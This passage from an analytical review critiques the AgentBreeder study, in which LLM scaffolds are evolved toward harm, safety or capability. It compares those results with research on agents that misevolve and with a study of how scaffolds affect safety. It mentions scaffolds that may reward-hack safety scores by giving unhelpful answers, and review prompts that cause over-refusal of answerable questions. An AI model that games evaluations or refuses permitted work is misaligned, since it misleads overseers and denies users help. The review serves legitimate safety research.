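Three results from the red-mode run by Rosser and Foerster matter most:

| Scaffold | DROP | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought, the most harmful seed | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| The most harmful evolved scaffold | 67.7 | 81.6 |
| The evolved scaffold with the best DROP score | 75.0 | 26.0 |

Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, because red mode exceeded every seed on harm with half as many generations as blue mode. They also conclude that a scaffold's capability can hide its vulnerability, since the most harmful scaffold did about as well on DROP as the seeds.

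The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. The harm scores of 81.6 and 76.8 differ by 4.8 points, but each has a margin of error of 4.8, which works out to a margin of 6.8 on the difference. Red mode may not have found anything less safe than a single prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning.

Red mode also had little room to improve, because Chain-of-Thought already gave unsafe answers to more than three quarters of the attack prompts. This partly explains the small gain, but it also undermines the comparison with blue mode, since a search that starts close to its goal can reach it in fewer generations even if the goal is no easier in general. Blue mode made much larger absolute gains in two of its three runs.

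The second conclusion has better support, although the last row of the table complicates it. The evolved scaffold with the best DROP score had the lowest harm score of any scaffold in the red-mode results, including the seeds. It gave safe answers to 74% of the attacks, even though the search rewarded unsafe answers. The selection rule allows this because the top DROP score is enough to keep a scaffold on the Pareto front.

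The two evolved scaffolds are 7.3 points apart on DROP and more than 55 points apart on harm. A developer who saw only their DROP scores could not tell which one was dangerous. Rosser and Foerster write in their slides that "Unsafe behaviour can hide behind strong capability," though strong capability can evidently accompany safe behaviour too.

### The seeds' scores change between experiments

All of these comparisons depend on the seeds, which Rosser and Foerster measured again for each experiment. Six of the seven seeds had similar safety scores in blue mode and red mode (Chain-of-Thought, for example, scored 29.2 and the equivalent of 23.2). The exception was Role Assignment, which scored 18.0 in blue mode and the equivalent of 53.6 in red mode.

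That gap of 35.6 points works out to more than four times the margin of error, and the paper doesn't explain it. The cause seems more likely to be a change to Role Assignment's code, or a mistake in recording its score, than a stricter judge or a harder sample of prompts, which would probably have changed the other six seeds' scores too.

Whichever score is right, one of the paper's results looks weaker. If it is 18.0, Role Assignment has a harm score of 82.0, so this seed was already as harmful as the best scaffold that red mode evolved. It also scored 75.8 on DROP, about eight points higher than that scaffold. If the right score is 53.6, Step-back Abstraction, at 40.8, was not the safest seed, and the blue-mode gains are measured from the wrong baseline.

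Another discrepancy is that one of the three unnamed seeds in the capability-only results has a safety score of 55.6 ± 4.6, almost 15 points above any seed in the blue-mode results. This seed could be Role Assignment again, since its score is close to 53.6. If the baseline were 55.6, the average blue-mode gain would fall from 79.4% to about 32%. The scaffolds from the DROP and MMLU runs would still score about 30 points above the baseline on safety, but the one from the GPQA run would score 6.4 points below it.

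This is the harshest baseline available, and it comes from a different set of measurements. Comparing scaffolds within one set, as Rosser and Foerster do, is normally better. But a seed's score can change by 35 points between experiments, so a headline figure that depends on one measurement of one seed isn't reliable. Testing all seven seeds several times on the same prompts would have fixed this for a small part of the project's budget.

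### What happens when the search ignores safety

Rosser and Foerster compared the scaffolds from the capability-only mode with the best ones from ADAS, which also searched for performance alone. They ran both on GPT-4o mini. The safety scores below include the blue-mode scaffolds for comparison, although those come from a separate experiment:

| Capability test | Listed seed with the best capability score | ADAS | Capability-only mode | Blue mode |
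|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 31.2 | 57.0 | 39.4 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 17.8 | 76.4 | 58.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA | 55.6 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 49.2 |

Optimising for capability alone did not consistently make scaffolds less safe. Compared with the seeds, the capability-only scaffolds were safer on DROP and MMLU but less safe on GPQA, and all three differences are larger than the margin of error. Rosser and Foerster conclude that a search which ignores safety does not push strongly towards safe or unsafe behaviour. This is a fair conclusion about direction, but the individual changes are large, ranging from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 40, so a developer who ran the search once could see a large change in either direction.

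More surprisingly, the ADAS scaffolds, which weren't selected for safety either, were 17 to 18 points safer than the capability-only scaffolds on every test. The ADAS scaffold for GPQA even scored higher than blue mode's scaffold for the same test, 61.0 against 49.2.

Some of these scaffolds may score as safe only because their answers are unhelpful. Rosser and Foerster don't report helpfulness for the ADAS and capability-only scaffolds, so we can't rule out reward hacking. A scaffold built for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, could easily get its safety score from the single-letter trick described earlier. The red-mode scaffold with the low harm score could have a similar problem, since DROP also calls for short answers.

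The capability-only scaffolds are also a more informative baseline for blue mode than the seeds, because they went through the same kind of search. Blue mode's calculated average gain in safety over them is about 59%. The gain is large on DROP and MMLU, but the 5.4-point difference on GPQA is within the margin of error. So the blue-mode additions together probably improved safety in two of the three runs.

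Other work has found that searching for better performance clearly reduced safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AFlow, which runs workflows written as code and uses the results to search for better ones. These workflows are much the same as scaffolds. After the search, the system refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed a coding agent's memory but not its model's weights. The agent worked through a set of ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so in many of the cases where the agent no longer refused, it still didn't produce working harmful code.

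These results are consistent with the capability-only runs. Each search ends with one program, whose effect on safety depends on details that a performance score doesn't measure. The loss of safety can be severe, as Shao and colleagues show, but the AgentBreeder results show that it isn't inevitable.

### Do two objectives produce more capable scaffolds than one?

Rosser and Foerster also claim that searching for capability and safety together improves capability more than searching for capability alone. They suggest a second benchmark gives the search a clearer signal about which scaffolds are good. If true, this result would be valuable because it would give developers a reason to include safety even if they cared only about performance.

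The comparison most favourable to the claim uses the blue-mode scaffold with the highest capability score on each test, whatever its safety or helpfulness. Each gain below is measured from the best seed in the same set of results:

| Test | Blue mode | Gain over best seed | Capability-only mode | Gain over best listed seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.0 | +1.0 | 72.3 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | +3.6 | 82.4 | −0.2 |
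| GPQA | 39.2 | +6.8 | 41.2 | +1.8 |

On this measure, optimizing for two objectives did better on MMLU and GPQA but not on DROP. None of the six differences from the best seed is larger than its margin of error. The GPQA result is especially doubtful because the capability-only scaffold scored higher than the blue-mode one. Blue mode shows a larger gain only because its best seed scored 32.4, while the best listed seed in the capability-only results scored 39.4. That seven-point gap is larger than either gain. The blue-mode scaffold that scored 39.2 is also the one whose helpfulness fell to 57.6.

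Even if the advantage is real, it might not come from a clearer signal. Blue mode's extra mutation prompts and its Pareto fronts, which can keep more parents in each cluster, could also help the search find better designs.

Neither mode improved much on the seeds. Rosser and Foerster offer three possible reasons: newer models may have memorised some benchmark answers, high starting scores make small improvements hard to distinguish from noise, and developers already train these models to reason in detail. That training would explain why scaffolds that prompt for more reasoning now help less than they did with GPT-3.5.

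### The average effect of ordinary scaffolds

AgentBreeder's experiments used one base model and a few selected scaffolds, so they can't establish what scaffolds usually do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, revised October 2026) addresses that question more directly. It reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three fixed scaffolds. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

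Pooled across models and benchmarks, the results were:

| Setup | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | The model answers once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and simple tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A critic reviews the answer, and the first agent may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

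ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered safety by 0.8 points, within the two-point range that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as practically no change. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

Part of the map-reduce loss occurs because most of the benchmark questions are multiple-choice, but the calls that work on the separate parts usually don't receive the answer options. Gringras restored the options for a sample of 200 bias and truthfulness questions on five models. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of them, and none for Llama 4. A developer who used this scaffold would still see worse answers, but the model hasn't necessarily become more willing to do harm.

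The multi-agent scaffold's near-zero average combines gains and losses. The scaffold's critic had instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic and false answers. Truthfulness rose by 4.1 points and resistance to sycophancy by 2.1. But accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

In a separate experiment, Gringras varied the instructions in a chain of four calls without changing the number of calls. Accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than four points for every model when the review instructions were minimal, but it fell for all six when the instructions told them aggressively to look for bias, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models more often answered that the question could not be settled, even when it could. This resembles the scaffolds in blue mode that became safer by refusing too much. The experiment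 also suggests that the wording of a scaffold's prompts, which AgentBreeder's mutations often change, can matter more than the number of agents.

The effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, while the pooled change was 0.4 points. The clearly unsafe requests in the refusal benchmark are the closest match to AgentBreeder's safety test. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of them when asked directly and 83.2% through map-reduce.

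Gringras also calculates that scaffold type explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure applies only to the particular scaffolds in that study, so it doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter in general or that AgentBreeder's large differences must be a mistake. Three of the four setups had nearly the same pooled score, and a calculation from the four pooled scores alone gives a share of about 0.4%. The same calculation for the two evolved red-mode scaffolds, with harm scores of 81.6 and 26.0, gives about 31%.

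The two studies are therefore compatible. Gringras measured the average effect of three standard designs, while AgentBreeder generated many designs and reported some of the most extreme. Even when the average effect is near zero, a search could still find scaffolds that make a model much safer or much less safe. The studies also measured different things. None of Gringras's benchmarks is built around attacks that disguise harmful requests, and AgentBreeder uses TruthfulQA, one of Gringras's four safety tests, to measure helpfulness.

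Gringras's results do count against Rosser and Foerster's broader suggestion, based on red mode, that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's resistance to attack than to strengthen it. Whether an ordinary scaffold makes a model more or less safe seems to depend on the model, the prompts and the kind of safety, so a developer would have to test the exact combination they plan to use.

### Text answers and actions

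AgentBreeder's safety score depends only on the final text that a scaffold returns. If one agent in a debate writes dangerous instructions and the last agent replaces them with a refusal, the scaffold counts as safe. That is reasonable when the user sees only the last answer, but if the first agent could send emails or run code, it might do harm before the last agent refused.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each member seems safe alone. For instance, each agent may do a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. A test that judges one text answer at a time can miss this.

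Rosser and Foerster call their focus on black-box evaluation a key limitation and propose tracing how agents interact with each other and with tools. Gringras's study doesn't address this limitation. Its ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. Gringras also did not test whether scaffolds affect more dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or deceiving the people who oversee the model.
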